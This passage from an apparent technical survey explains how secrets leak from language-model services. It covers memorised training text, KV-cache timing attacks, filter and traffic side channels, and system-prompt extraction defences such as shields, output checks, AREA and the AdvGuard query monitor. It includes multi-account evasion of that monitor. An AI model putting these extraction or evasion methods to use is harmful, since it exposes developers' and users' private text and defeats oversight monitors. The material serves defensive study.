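Less famous text seems to be harder to recover. On the near-verbatim test, 2.57% of the Wikipedia passages were extractable from OLMo 2 32B. Cooper and colleagues' figures for *The Great Gatsby* imply that about 39% of its passages were extractable from Llama 2 70B. The comparison is rough because the Llama model is larger and was trained on different data. The weak results for *Killer Instinct* and *The Duchess War* also suggest that many published books are much harder to recover than *Harry Potter*.

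But none of this text is private, and even an obscure Wikipedia article probably has copies elsewhere. The same researchers tested models on emails from Enron, the collapsed energy company, and found that exact wording accounted for more of the near-verbatim risk in larger models. These emails have been public for years and researchers use them widely, so they are also weak evidence about the risk to a message that appeared once in a training set.

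A model can learn something about a rare string in training without making the string practical to recover. Suppose that training on a document raises the probability of a six-character code from one in 57 billion to one in a million. Even with the right opening words, a questioner would need about 3 million tries for a 95% chance of seeing the code. In that many tries it would appear about three times on average, among millions of other codes, some of which the model might produce more often. Someone with the weights could use beam search to look for likely codes directly, which would work better, but they would still need a reason to believe that the top result was the real one.

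The Claude document shows that text doesn't have to be famous or public to be recoverable. But Anthropic deliberately trained the model on it, possibly many times, whereas a private email would usually enter a training set by accident. Low average recovery rates should also only partly reassure the person who wrote the email. If a model can reproduce 1% of the passages in a very large dataset, that is still many passages, and it is hard to tell from the average which ones they are. To measure the risk for rare text, developers could plant random strings in the training data a known number of times and test how many repetitions are needed for a questioner to recover them.

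## How side-channel attacks differ

A model can reveal only text that is in its context or its weights, whatever an attacker asks. The system around the model may hold other text, for example in a cache of recent prompts or a filter's list of forbidden passages. An attacker may be able to learn about that text through a *side channel*, which is a signal in the system's behaviour, such as the delay before a reply, the size of a network packet or a filter's reaction.

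Under the definition in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023), a system has a privacy side channel if an attacker who probes the components around the model can learn significantly more than an equally capable attacker could learn from the model alone. In cryptography, the term usually refers to information leaked by a system's implementation, for example through its power consumption, and measuring such leaks may require physical access. The attacks in the paper need only black-box access.

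Some side-channel attackers send requests and measure how the system responds, so they can base each request on earlier results. Others only record other people's traffic, so they have no queries to choose.

### Choosing inputs by entropy

Researchers chose side-channel measurements by how much they would reveal long before anyone applied the idea to chatbots. In 2007, Boris Köpf and David Basin published an information-theoretic model of adaptive side-channel attacks on cryptographic keys. The attacker chooses an input, measures something such as the running time, and rules out every key that would have given a different measurement. Each input divides the remaining keys into groups, one for each possible measurement, and an attack is a tree of these divisions. A designer can use the model to estimate how much entropy an attack would leave after a given number of steps.

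Later researchers wrote programs that construct such attacks automatically. The method in *Incremental Adaptive Attack Synthesis* (Saha, Eiers and colleagues, 2019) starts from the code of a function that handles a secret:

1. Find every path the function can take, how long each one runs, and which combinations of secret and input lead to it. Merge paths whose running times are too close to tell apart.
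2. For a possible input, count how many of the remaining secrets would produce each running time. These counts give the probability of each result.
3. Search for the input with the highest expected information gain.
4. Use that input, discard the secrets that don't fit the measured time, and repeat.

One example is a function that checks a four-digit PIN one digit at a time and stops at the first wrong digit. It runs 63 instructions if the first digit is wrong, 78 if only the first is right, and 123 if the whole PIN is right. The running time therefore reveals how many of the leading digits are correct. With timing, the first guess gives the attacker 0.52 bits of information about the PIN, compared with 0.0015 bits if the attacker learns only whether the whole PIN is right. The attack program found the PIN 1337 in 27 guesses. The same strategy would take 19 guesses on average over all PINs,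 compared with about 5,000 without the timing.

The PIN example doesn't need the entropy score, because any guess that fits the earlier results is as good as any other. The score matters more in a second example, where the running time reveals whether a two-letter secret comes after the guess in alphabetical order. Finding the secret took 20 steps when guesses only had to fit the earlier results, but nine when they were chosen to maximise information, because the program was in effect doing a binary search.

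Saha and colleagues assume that the same input always produces the same measurement. Their method also needs the code of the function being attacked, and no comparable short program describes how a language model's replies depend on its system prompt. The software that stores recent prompts follows much simpler rules, so an attacker can predict its behaviour better than the model's.

### Timing a shared cache

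Before a model writes the first token of a reply, it has to process the whole prompt. For each token it computes numbers called keys and values, which depend only on that token and the ones before it. Two prompts that begin with the same tokens therefore have the same keys and values up to the first difference. Serving software saves these numbers in a *KV cache* and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. If customers share the cache, one customer's prompt may run faster because another customer recently sent the same opening.

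An attacker who knows the start of someone else's prompt can add a guess for the next token, send the result and time the reply. A faster reply suggests the guess is right. The attacker keeps that token and guesses the next, recovering the prompt one token at a time, as with confirmed prefixes in the six-character code. The attack doesn't require the model to output anything about the prompt, so training the model to refuse doesn't prevent it.

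Song, Pang and colleagues (2024) used this method to recover system prompts in *The Early Bird Catches the Leak*. Over a local network, they attacked a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model running on SGLang, an open-source serving program. They estimated that the model takes about 0.45 milliseconds to process a new token and less than 0.001 milliseconds to load a saved one.

Ordinary variation in the hardware can hide a gap this small. Song and colleagues measured the noise beforehand with 4,000 correct and 4,000 incorrect guesses. A single timing identified 88% of the correct guesses and wrongly accepted 10% of the incorrect ones, which gives a capacity of about 0.5 bits per timing. They then took ten timings per guess and accepted the guess if more than half indicated a match. This identified 99% of correct guesses and wrongly accepted 0.3% of incorrect ones. If the errors had been independent,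 the rate of wrong acceptances would have been about 0.015%, so some of the noise probably affected several timings at once.

The attacker also needs good guesses. Song and colleagues trained a small model on public system prompts to suggest likely next tokens, and limited the attack to 80 attempts per position. They report 89.0% accuracy, with an average of 5.57 guesses and 111.46 queries per recovered token. That is about 20 queries per guess, which is consistent with timing each guess ten times and a deliberately wrong one ten times for comparison.

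An 89.0% success rate per token is too low to recover a long prompt. If each token has an 11% chance of stopping the attack, the attacker recovers about eight tokens on average before getting stuck. Of the 200 prompts Song and colleagues attacked, the best 100 averaged only 11.58 recovered tokens. The longest recovery was 81 tokens, which took 10,260 queries. The researchers say the main limit was the model that suggested guesses, not the timing, so a better model could help the attack recover more tokens.

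The attack also requires a target that accepts requests without the system prompt in front, as Song and colleagues' target did. In an ordinary chat, the software places the system prompt before the user's message, so the attacker can't test a guess about how the system prompt begins. The attacker's own guesses also enter the cache, where they could cause false matches, so the researchers cleared the cache by sending 15 unrelated requests, which took about five seconds. They then sent a normal message to load the system prompt again. The reported query counts appear to leave out these extra requests.

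Song and colleagues also tested 11 commercial services in August 2024 and found signs of prefix caching in seven, including services from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They describe repeating their own requests, so the test shows that the services reused prompts, but not that one customer could detect another's. In a separate experiment, they built a document-summary application on DeepSeek's public service in which all users shared the developer's account. By timing replies, one user could tell whether another had recently submitted a particular document, with 89% accuracy and a 5% false-positive rate. The attacker already had the documents, so the attack recovered no new text.

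*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) examined when an attacker can detect the difference in timing. The difference grew with the length of the shared text and the size of the model, and was negligible for a model with half a billion parameters. It shrank on faster hardware and almost disappeared on a busy server, where requests spent so long waiting in a queue. An attacker who measured the noise on a quiet server could therefore misread the timings on a busy one.

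### Guessing 16 tokens at once

Song and colleagues could confirm one token at a time because SGLang finds the exact point at which two prompts diverge. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, reports that version 0.26.0 of vLLM, another widely used serving program, compares prompts in blocks of 16 tokens by default and no longer allows blocks of one. With the default setting, an attacker must guess all 16 tokens in a block correctly before that block speeds up the reply.

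The table compares the average number of guesses with and without this restriction, assuming that every guess at a token is equally likely to be right and that the timing measurements contain no errors.

| Chance of guessing each token | 16 tokens, confirming each one | 16 tokens, confirming only the block |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 18 guesses | 5 guesses |
| 0.5 | 32 guesses | 65,536 guesses |
| 0.25 | 64 guesses | about 4.3 billion guesses |

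If each token has a 0.5 chance of being guessed correctly, a full block of 16 tokens is right about once in 65,536 tries. Addagada's figure of about 10⁸³ possible blocks is much larger because it treats all 152,000 tokens in the vocabulary as equally likely, whereas real text is more predictable. At the rough 3 bits per token used earlier for a system prompt, a block has 48 bits of entropy, equivalent to about 280 trillion equally likely possibilities, which is still far too many to try.

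Blocks offer little protection for text that is almost entirely predictable, as the first row shows. Song and colleagues saw both effects when they simulated blocks of up to four tokens. The recovery rate fell from 91.5% for single tokens to 49.0% for blocks of four, but the recovered tokens took fewer queries each because they came from easily predicted prompts.

The main exception is a form or template. Suppose an application always sends "Show transactions for account" followed by an eight-digit number and a month. An attacker who knows the template has at most 100 million account numbers to try, whatever the block size, and fewer if the first digits identify a bank branch. To check whether someone recently asked about a particular account, the attacker has to test only one number, which Addagada counts as a single request.

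That count ignores noise in the timings. In Addagada's measurements on a 7-billion-parameter model, the first token took 149.6 milliseconds with nothing cached and 32.8 with a 2,119-token opening cached, a saving of about 0.055 milliseconds per cached token. If the template is already in the cache, a correct account number saves only the time needed to process the block containing it and any matching text that follows. One block would save about 0.9 milliseconds, so the attacker would probably need repeated timings unless the template continues well past the number.

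Addagada's paper is a single-author preprint. Its timings are real measurements, but its attack success rates come from simulations. It also credits Song and colleagues with 100% token recovery, while their own paper reports 89.0%. Experiments do support the point about templates, though. According to Addagada, a 2024 attack called InputSnatch recovered the name of a disease from structured prompts 62% of the time, but a description of symptoms only 13.5% of the time. The gap makes sense, since there are far fewer common diseases than ways to describe symptoms.

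Private details can also be predictable from the surrounding text. Pennas and colleagues hid such details in four collections of prompts and had BERT, an older language model, fill them in. BERT recovered 23% to 53% of them, depending on the collection, without using any timings.

### A filter that answers yes or no

Some services filter out replies that copy training text word for word. Debenedetti and colleagues show that this filter can reveal the text it is meant to protect. If the model outputs a sequence, the attacker knows it is not on the filter's list. The attacker can also test a candidate sequence by creating a context in which the model would almost certainly output it. If the candidate doesn't appear, the filter probably blocked it, so it is probably from the training data.

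The researchers tested this on GPT-Neo, a family of open models, with a filter that listed every 20-token sequence in the training set. They added 1,000 private login keys to the filter's list but did not train the models on them, so the models' weights contained no information about the keys. Starting from the standard key header, the attack recovered about 90% of the keys, one token at a time, using an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries per key.

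The information came from the filter's list, and the model only passed the candidates to the filter. Each key had roughly 3,000 to 4,000 bits of entropy, and a query yielded about 0.01 bits on average because most queries ruled out only one possible next token.

The test for each candidate was right more than 99.9% of the time, but with over 10,000 possible next tokens, an error rate of 0.1% could still produce ten false matches at every step. The attack ruled these out by following each match further. No continuation of a wrong token matches the filter's list, so the search backtracks. Similarly, if an attacker timing a cache accepts a wrong token, no later guess speeds up the reply. An attacker has no such check when a model confabulates, because the model can continue a wrong answer indefinitely.

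The key experiment simulated a leak, but Debenedetti and colleagues also tested a deployed filter in GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They checked whether Copilot would output pieces of code added to a public project on different dates. It could output every piece added after October 2021, which suggests that its developers last collected training data around then. The researchers already had the code, so they learned about the training set's contents without recovering any hidden text.

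Other components can leak information in similar ways. Models ignore text beyond a maximum length, so an attacker can work out how many tokens a piece of text contains by checking whether adding it causes an earlier fact to be cut off. Debenedetti and colleagues used about 820 million queries to recover the whole vocabulary of GPT-2 this way, including several Reddit usernames that had presumably appeared often in its training data. They also studied a security filter that rejects images resembling any that other users have submitted. By submitting an image, an attacker in their test could tell with perfect accuracy whether someone else had already sent it.

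### Listening to encrypted traffic

The attacks described so far all involve sending requests to the system, but an eavesdropper on the same network may be able to learn something without sending any. Encryption hides the contents of a conversation, but it doesn't hide when packets travel and may not hide how large they are. Many chat services send a reply a few tokens at a time, so the sequence of packet sizes and delays depends on the text. If each packet contained a single token, the packet's size could reveal the token's length.

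Two attacks from 2025 use encrypted traffic. Whisper Leak infers the topic of a conversation, and NetEcho tries to reconstruct the conversation itself. Both attacks use patterns learned from known conversations, much as an inverter learns to infer prompts from replies. The eavesdropper can't ask a follow-up question or have the user repeat the conversation to average out the noise. Different sentences can also produce similar traffic, so a reconstruction may be plausible but inexact.

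A topic detector doesn't need the exact words, but most of its detections can still be wrong if the topic is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is about the topic, and the detector flags 90% of these conversations and 1% of the others. It would make about 110 false detections for every correct one.

### Comparison with reply-based methods

| | Replies | Shared-cache timing | Filter on training text | Encrypted traffic |
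|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose secret | The application's developer, or the source of training text | Another developer or user | The source of text on the filter's list | The user under observation |
| Information per observation | From nothing to a whole recitation | At most about 1 bit for a match or no match | At most 1 bit | Varies with the length and pattern of the traffic |
| Can the attacker measure the noise first? | Only with a good imitation of the service | Yes, but it changes with server load | Yes, with text known to be on or off the list | Yes, by recording their own conversations |
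| Are partial guesses confirmed? | Not reliably | Yes, by token or block | Yes, one token at a time after a known opening | The attacker makes no guesses |
| Who can repair the leak? | The model's developer can reduce it | Whoever runs the serving software | Whoever runs the filter | The chat service |

The largest practical difference is that a side-channel attack may reach other users' text. A model can't recite another user's message if the software never puts that message in its context, but the cache may still contain it, although usually not for long. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) lists cache lifetimes of five minutes for Anthropic, five to ten for OpenAI, an hour by default for Google, and hours to days for DeepSeek. At Song and colleagues' rate, recovering 20 tokens within five minutes would take more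 than seven queries a second. An attacker can reload a system prompt by sending the application another message, but can't make a stranger repeat a private question. Clearing the cache to remove earlier guesses would also remove the text the attacker wants.

Recovering a system prompt through timing takes far more queries than a successful request to recite it. The 1,168-token prompt in Zheng and colleagues' tests would take about 130,000 queries at 111.46 per token, even if the attacker never got stuck. Chu and colleagues list 148 to 306 requests per token for PromptPeek, another cache attack. Timing takes so many queries because each observation carries little information. *CACHEPRUNE* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a probe as a yes-or-no answer about whether the cache reused something, and *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) allows at most a few bits. Timing is therefore more useful when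 the model won't recite the text or has no access to it.

Side-channel results are much easier to interpret than a chatbot's replies. A cache hit always means the same thing, and an attacker can measure how often the timing is wrong by sending known text. Practice on a chatbot is a less reliable guide. Fairoze and colleagues found that even a different confidentiality instruction can change how well a trained decoder works.

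An attacker could also use a cache to check a system prompt recovered another way, because the cache compares exact tokens. If the whole recovered text matches, every token is right, which is much stronger evidence than agreement between several replies. If it doesn't match, the attacker can find the first mistake by binary search, because only openings that end before the mistake match. For a 1,168-token text, that would take about 11 yes-or-no tests, each repeated enough times to overcome the noise in the timings. The attacker would need to share a cache with the application and reproduce any formatting that the software adds.

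Side-channel leaks are also easier to repair completely than leaks through a model's replies. The operator of a shared cache can stop sharing it between customers, which removes the timing signal between them without changing the model, although replies become slower and more expensive to produce. A service can remove or redesign a filter that reveals its own list. But no one can remove all information about a system prompt from a model's replies, because the prompt is there to change them.

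## Defences that limit what a sequence of questions reveals

Suppose an operator could guarantee that no answer reveals more than 0.05 bits about a hidden string. A rough form of the Fano bound then gives the number of queries a questioner would need as the string's entropy, in effect its *leakage budget*, divided by 0.05. That is about 715 queries for the 35.7-bit code from the SaTML competition, 2,560 for a random 128-bit key and 70,000 for a system prompt with 3,500 bits of entropy.

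### Why an average is unsafe

The limit has to apply to every answer, because a model that reveals little on average can still recite the whole code. Suppose a model recites the code with probability 1 in 715 and otherwise gives the same refusal whatever the code is. It also reveals 0.05 bits per answer on average, but a single recitation uses up the whole budget. Someone who sends 100 requests has a 13% chance of getting the code.

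For the 3,500-bit system prompt, the same average allows one recitation in 70,000 replies. A service that answers a million messages a day could recite its prompt 14 times a day and stay within the limit, probably mostly to people who asked for it.

Channel capacity is an average too, so a low capacity does not rule out a rare recitation. A safer rule limits how far any single answer can change the questioner's beliefs:

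P(a | s, q) ≤ 1.035 × P(a | q), for every string s and every answer a

By Bayes' rule, no answer can then multiply the probability of any string by more than 2^0.05, or about 1.035. After 100 answers, the probability of the true code has risen at most 32-fold, from one in 57 billion to one in 1.8 billion.

No chatbot operator can check this rule, because nobody knows the probability of every reply under every possible string. The defences researchers have tested on system prompts reduce leakage in experiments but do not guarantee any limit on it. Nayan and colleagues say that the drop in leakage they measured with their own system does not establish formal confidentiality.

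| Defence | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Instructions not to disclose | The chance that a request produces a recitation |
| Replacing the prompt's text | What a recitation would contain |
| Checking replies | How much of a recitation reaches the user |
| Withholding token probabilities | The information in an ordinary answer |
| Rate limits | The number of answers a user gets per day |
| Monitoring across queries | The number of answers before the service blocks the user |
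| Deduplication and differential privacy | What the weights hold |

### Telling the model not to disclose

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that forbids disclosure. Zheng and colleagues tested JustAsk against such a sentence and against much longer "attack-aware" instructions, which described known types of extraction request and how to respond to them. The table gives the embedding similarity between the recovered text and the true prompt.

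| Model | No defence | Plain prohibition | Attack-aware instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

The plain prohibition reduced the average similarity between the recovered text and the true prompt by 6.0%, and the attack-aware instructions reduced it by 18.4%. With Claude Opus 4.5, similarity was slightly higher with the prohibition than without it.

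These percentages are hard to convert into an amount of information revealed, because even a description of a typical assistant would resemble these test prompts. If such a description scored 0.5, for example, the attack-aware instructions would have removed about 60% of the similarity that came from the real prompt. The instructions also seem to describe much the same strategies as JustAsk uses, so they might work less well against an unfamiliar attack.

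Das and colleagues, who count an attack as successful only if the similarity is at least 0.9, found that a plain instruction was a much better defence on some models. On GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, their attacks succeeded 29% to 99% of the time without a defence, depending on the request and the set of prompts, and never succeeded with the instruction. On Gemma-2, an open model, 65% to 75% of attacks still succeeded with the instruction.

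The two studies may not conflict. An instruction can stop a model from reciting its prompt without stopping it from describing the contents, which would lower the success rate to zero and the average similarity by only a few per cent. Das and colleagues also used fixed requests, whereas JustAsk could try another strategy after a refusal. The results Das and colleagues report for defended models need some caution, because the success rates are identical for three different attacks on each model and set of prompts. Three attacks could plausibly all score zero, but they are unlikely to have all scored exactly 78.70%.

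### Searching for a better instruction

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, let a language model search for the wording of the instruction. Their method, Prompt Sensitivity Minimization, leaves the developer's prompt unchanged and adds a short "shield" at the end:

1. GPT-4o-mini proposes five shields.
2. A program adds each one to the prompt, sends 50 extraction requests and measures r, the ROUGE-L recall of each reply.
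3. The program also asks ordinary questions and checks that the answers are still about as close to a set of reference answers as they were without the shield.
4. GPT-4o-mini sees the ten best shields so far, with their scores, and proposes five more. The search runs for up to ten rounds.

The leakage score combines the 50 replies in a way that emphasises the worst one:

L = (1/10) × ln Σ exp(10 × r)

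If one request recovers the whole prompt and the other 49 recover nothing, the average recall is only 0.02 but L is 1.00, so L is a sensible alternative to the average. The search can still stop too early, because it accepts a shield once L is below 0.65, when a single request could recover up to 64% of the prompt's words in order.

Jawad and Brunel tested the shields on 60 system prompts and three small OpenAI models, using extraction requests that were not used in the search. On GPT-4.1-mini, with prompts written for applications, requests from the Raccoon catalogue revealed the prompt's full meaning 59% of the time on average. A plain prohibition lowered this to 51%, and PSM lowered it to 5%. The highest rate for PSM in any test was 13%, and ordinary answers stayed about as good as before.

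These rates are again averages over requests, while an attacker needs only one request to work. If each of the 59 requests in the catalogue had an independent 5% chance of success, trying them all would recover the prompt 95% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because the same few prompts may have leaked repeatedly, but the paper reports only the average. It also didn't test attacks adapted to the shield.

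ProxyPrompt, as Jawad and Brunel describe it, replaces the system prompt with optimised vectors that make the model behave the same way but mean nothing if someone extracts them. The developer needs access to the model's weights to do this. If the model recited its prompt, it would no longer reveal the original wording. The rules remain exposed to inversion, because the model still has to follow them in its ordinary replies.

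### Checking the reply before the user sees it

An output filter checks each reply for text from the system prompt. A simple version blocks any reply that shares five consecutive words with the prompt. In the GPT-4.1-mini test, this filter reduced the success rate of the Raccoon requests from 59% to 3%. The success rate was 48% when the same requests also asked for the reply in another language, because the translated words didn't match the prompt. A visible block can also confirm a guess, as happens with filters on training text.

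PromptKeeper avoids both problems in principle. It uses a statistical test on the likelihood of a reply to decide whether the reply reveals the prompt. If so, it discards the reply and has the model write another using a dummy prompt. The new reply reveals nothing about the real prompt unless the attacker can tell that the original was replaced.

The difficulty is that the test raises false alarms. According to Yang and colleagues, it relies on the likelihoods of harmless replies falling in a fairly narrow range, but the likelihoods of answers to open-ended questions vary much more. The system then treats some ordinary answers as leaks, and the users who asked those questions get a reply that the model generated without its instructions.

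Results for PromptKeeper differ widely between studies. Nayan and colleagues found that it reduced exact recovery to 1% or less on four small open models. Yang and colleagues tested it on Llama-3.1-8B and found almost as much leakage as with ordinary defensive instructions. Both results could be right, because Yang and colleagues used different attacks and a looser measure that counts paraphrases.

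### Leakage against usefulness

Yang and colleagues compared seven defences on a benchmark called LeakBench, which has 50 system prompts, 200 extraction requests for each of three open models, and about 100 ordinary questions per prompt. A language model gave the replies separate scores from 1 to 10 for how much of the system prompt they revealed and how well they answered ordinary questions. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B, including those for AREA, the researchers' own defence.

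| Defence | Leakage (lower is better) | Answer quality (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

PromptObfuscation and SysVec, like ProxyPrompt, replace the prompt with learned vectors. They leaked the least but made the model's answers to ordinary questions worse, probably because the training examples did not cover every instruction in the original prompt.

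AREA keeps the original text. Yang and colleagues designed it after studying *attention*, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. In successful attacks, the model gave most of its attention to the attacker's message and very little to the defensive instruction. AREA therefore adds a few learned vectors straight after that instruction. Training adjusts them to draw attention to the instruction, to produce a set refusal when someone asks for the prompt, and to leave other answers unchanged. This takes about nine minutes per system prompt on one high-end GPU. Training requires the model's weights, so a developer who rents a model can't add AREA without the platform's help.

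The researchers then attacked AREA with full knowledge of how it works. Requests designed to defeat it scored between 1.00 and 1.34 for leakage, compared with 6.09 to 7.54 for the same requests without a defence. An automated attacker that rewrote its requests after seeing the replies did slightly better over time, but still recovered much less than it did from an undefended model.

AREA did worst when the researchers gave the attacker help that a real one would lack, by comparing the result of each candidate request with the true prompt and keeping the best request in every round. After 90 rounds, the recovered text was mostly paraphrase and had an embedding similarity of about 0.67 to the prompt, roughly what attackers achieved in the main benchmark against an ordinary defensive instruction. The gap between the two automated attackers suggests that AREA benefits from the attacker's uncertainty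 about which replies are genuine. Anything that reduces this uncertainty, such as a published part of the prompt or a filter that confirms guesses, could weaken the defence.

The quality scores matter more for complicated applications. In a test on three software agents, AREA preserved normal behaviour in all three. PromptObfuscation preserved it only in an agent that mainly had to keep up a persona, and did much worse on one with a long list of rules.

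### Fewer details and fewer answers

A service can reduce the information in each answer by withholding token probabilities. This made attacks about ten times as long in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments, and it makes the most accurate inversion methods unusable. The service also has to remove the logit bias option, because attackers can otherwise use it to measure the probabilities by binary search. These measures don't stop the model from reciting its prompt or memorised text, since an attacker needs only the text of the answer to read it.

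Rate limits reduce the number of answers a user can get. At 50 answers a day and no more than 0.05 bits each, a user learns at most 2.5 bits a day, and recovering the six-character code takes more than two weeks. If the operator also changes the code every week, the chance of guessing it never rises above about one in 300,000. But ten accounts working together could learn 25 bits a day and recover the code in less than two days.

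A rate limit is much less useful against recitation. JustAsk needed an average of 2.8 messages per model, well below any limit that ordinary users would tolerate. A rate limit also would not have stopped the trained decoder that recovered four-digit numbers from Claude Opus 4.6, because the attacker sent only four messages to the target and did the rest of the work elsewhere. A limit would slow down attacks that take hundreds or thousands of queries, such as extracting a whole book or timing a cache.

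### How AdvGuard monitors a series of queries

Each message in a long attack may look harmless, but an attacker who keeps rewording one request will produce a set of unusually similar messages. AdvGuard, from Nayan and colleagues, looks for such sets within a user's session. It reads only the user's messages, and never the system prompt or the replies:

1. A classifier scores each message by itself. AdvGuard blocks the message if the score is above 0.8.
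2. It converts every other message into an embedding and finds the most similar earlier message. If the similarity is above a threshold, it links the two. The threshold comes from 10,000 harmless queries, so that unrelated messages usually remain unlinked.
3. It adds up the similarities of all the links in each connected group. Once a group has 30 messages, a statistical test checks whether its total is unusually high.
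4. A small neural network examines the pattern of links in any group that fails the test. If it classifies the group as an attack, AdvGuard blocks the rest of the session.

Because each message links to at most one earlier message, a group of 30 has 29 links. If each link has a similarity of 0.8, the total is 23.2, whereas three related questions joined by two links of 0.6 total only 1.2. Someone editing an essay paragraph by paragraph could also get a high total, so AdvGuard needs the fourth step. The neural network can distinguish a chain, in which each message resembles the last, from a star of variations on a single message, even when both have the same total.

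The researchers mixed queries from four published attacks with nine times as many harmless ones. AdvGuard detected between 91% and 100% of the attack queries and wrongly flagged at most 3.4% of the harmless ones. Attacks are probably much rarer in real traffic. If they made up one query in 1,000, a false-alarm rate of 3.4% would mean about 34 false alarms for every attack query. But the false-alarm rate depended heavily on the kind of harmless query. In half of the 20 tests it was below 0.1%, low enough that attack queries would outnumber false alarms even at one in 1,000.

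AdvGuard was also placed between two automated attacks, PLeak and LeakAgent, and four small open models. Without a defence, the attacks recovered 73% to 95% of prompts exactly. With AdvGuard, the exact-match rate fell to between 0% and 1%, and the substring-match rate was between 1% and 9%. PromptKeeper did about as well in the same test, so AdvGuard's main advantage is that it needs less access. In the worst case, LeakAgent's recovered text still had a ROUGE-L score of 0.52, which suggests that some wording leaked.

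These tests favour a system that looks for long series of similar messages. PLeak, for example, develops its requests on a substitute model and normally sends the target only a few finished ones. For attacks of this kind, the tests sent the target every candidate request. A short attack ends before any group reaches 30 messages, so only the classifier in the first step can detect it. On its own, that classifier caught at least 95% of attack messages in one set of tests but only 69% in another.

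Checking only after thirty messages can also be too late to protect a short secret. If the classifier missed the halving questions and the model answered them truthfully, the first 30 of the 36 would reduce 57 billion possible codes to about 53 before AdvGuard first examined the group. If each answer revealed at most 0.05 bits, those 30 questions would reveal at most 1.5 bits. Monitoring works better when another defence limits what each answer reveals.

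Nayan and colleagues exclude several kinds of attack from their claims:

- cooperation between accounts, or between sessions that the service can't connect
- side channels
- access to the model's weights or training process
- compromised infrastructure
- attacks that arrive only through retrieved documents or tools

The first exclusion is probably the most important in practice, since opening a second account is often easy. An attacker could keep each account below 30 related messages and combine the answers. The researchers argue that spreading queries out or constantly rewording them would make an attack slower and more expensive, but they did not test an attacker who used these methods to avoid detection. The two attacks in their experiment could respond to refusals, but neither was built to defeat AdvGuard.

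### Protecting text in the training data

Defences that act on a system prompt do not protect memorised text. Output filters and rate limits still help, and a developer can also change what the model learns.

*Deduplication* means removing repeated passages from the training data, including near copies if the developer can find them. Models are more likely to memorise text that is repeated often, so this lowers the chance of a recitation. However, it removes only the copies that the developer's search recognises, and quotations scattered across thousands of reviews and articles may be too short to match. A model can also memorise a passage that appears only once.

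*Differential privacy* limits how much any one record can affect the trained model. Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. The procedure is differentially private if, for every set of possible results O:

P(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

Smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Developers usually provide this protection by limiting how much each training example can affect each update to the weights, then adding random noise. The noise tends to make the model less accurate, and training costs more.

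Suppose one email in the training data contains a random six-character code. An attacker who knows nothing about it has a one in 57 billion chance of guessing it. If ε is 8 and δ is small enough to ignore, training on the email can raise that chance by a factor of at most e⁸, or about 3,000, to one in 19 million. The leakage budget for a system prompt can run out, but this limit holds however many questions the attacker asks, because it applies to the weights and every answer comes from them.

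The guarantee covers one record, so its strength depends on how the developer defines a record and how many records contain the secret. If the code appears in four emails, the factor rises to e³², which is larger than the number of possible codes, so the guarantee provides no protection. Deduplication therefore makes differential privacy more useful. Neither method would do much to protect a famous novel that people quote all over the web.

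### Whether system prompts should contain secrets

OWASP's advice to keep sensitive data out of the system prompt is hard to dispute for passwords and access keys, because no sequence of questions can extract them from a model that never receives them. The travel-planning application that leaked a mapping key could have kept the key in ordinary software that the model called to plan a route.

The same applies to limits and permissions. If the payment system rejects any refund above 50 dollars, an attacker gains little by learning the limit or by persuading the chatbot to ignore it. An application that answers questions about customer records can fetch only the records the current user is allowed to see.

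Many developers do not follow this advice, or do not know about it. Yang and colleagues found private documents or other knowledge-base content in 4.7% of the leaked prompts, and personal details of the developer, such as a phone number or home address, in 2.9%. They contacted 368 developers, many of whom were surprised that users could extract their prompts. Some, including the developer of the travel application, then removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys. A leaked key is useless once it has been cancelled, but none of the defences in this section can fully protect text that stays in the prompt.

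Some companies publish their prompts, as xAI has done for Grok. They lose whatever advantage secrecy gave them, but a leak can no longer embarrass them, and outsiders can check the model's instructions and notice when they change.

Confidentiality is easier to justify when the text has to be in the context and its value depends on other people not having it. A detailed prompt may take months to develop, and a competitor could copy it in minutes. Users can infer many of its rules from ordinary replies, but a full copy saves them the effort, so a defence that needs almost no extra computation may be worth adding. Accepting much worse answers to protect the wording makes less sense, because a competitor could roughly reconstruct it anyway.

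Rules for detecting abuse are the hardest case. A few of the leaked prompts (0.8%) contained a platform's internal instructions for resisting jailbreaks, and Zheng and colleagues argue that attackers can use such text to find the exceptions a model will accept. Keeping these rules secret may delay an attack, but a platform can't cancel a leaked rule as it would a leaked access key, and a replacement helps only until it leaks too. Where possible, it is safer to enforce the rule in separate software that still works when attackers know what it does.
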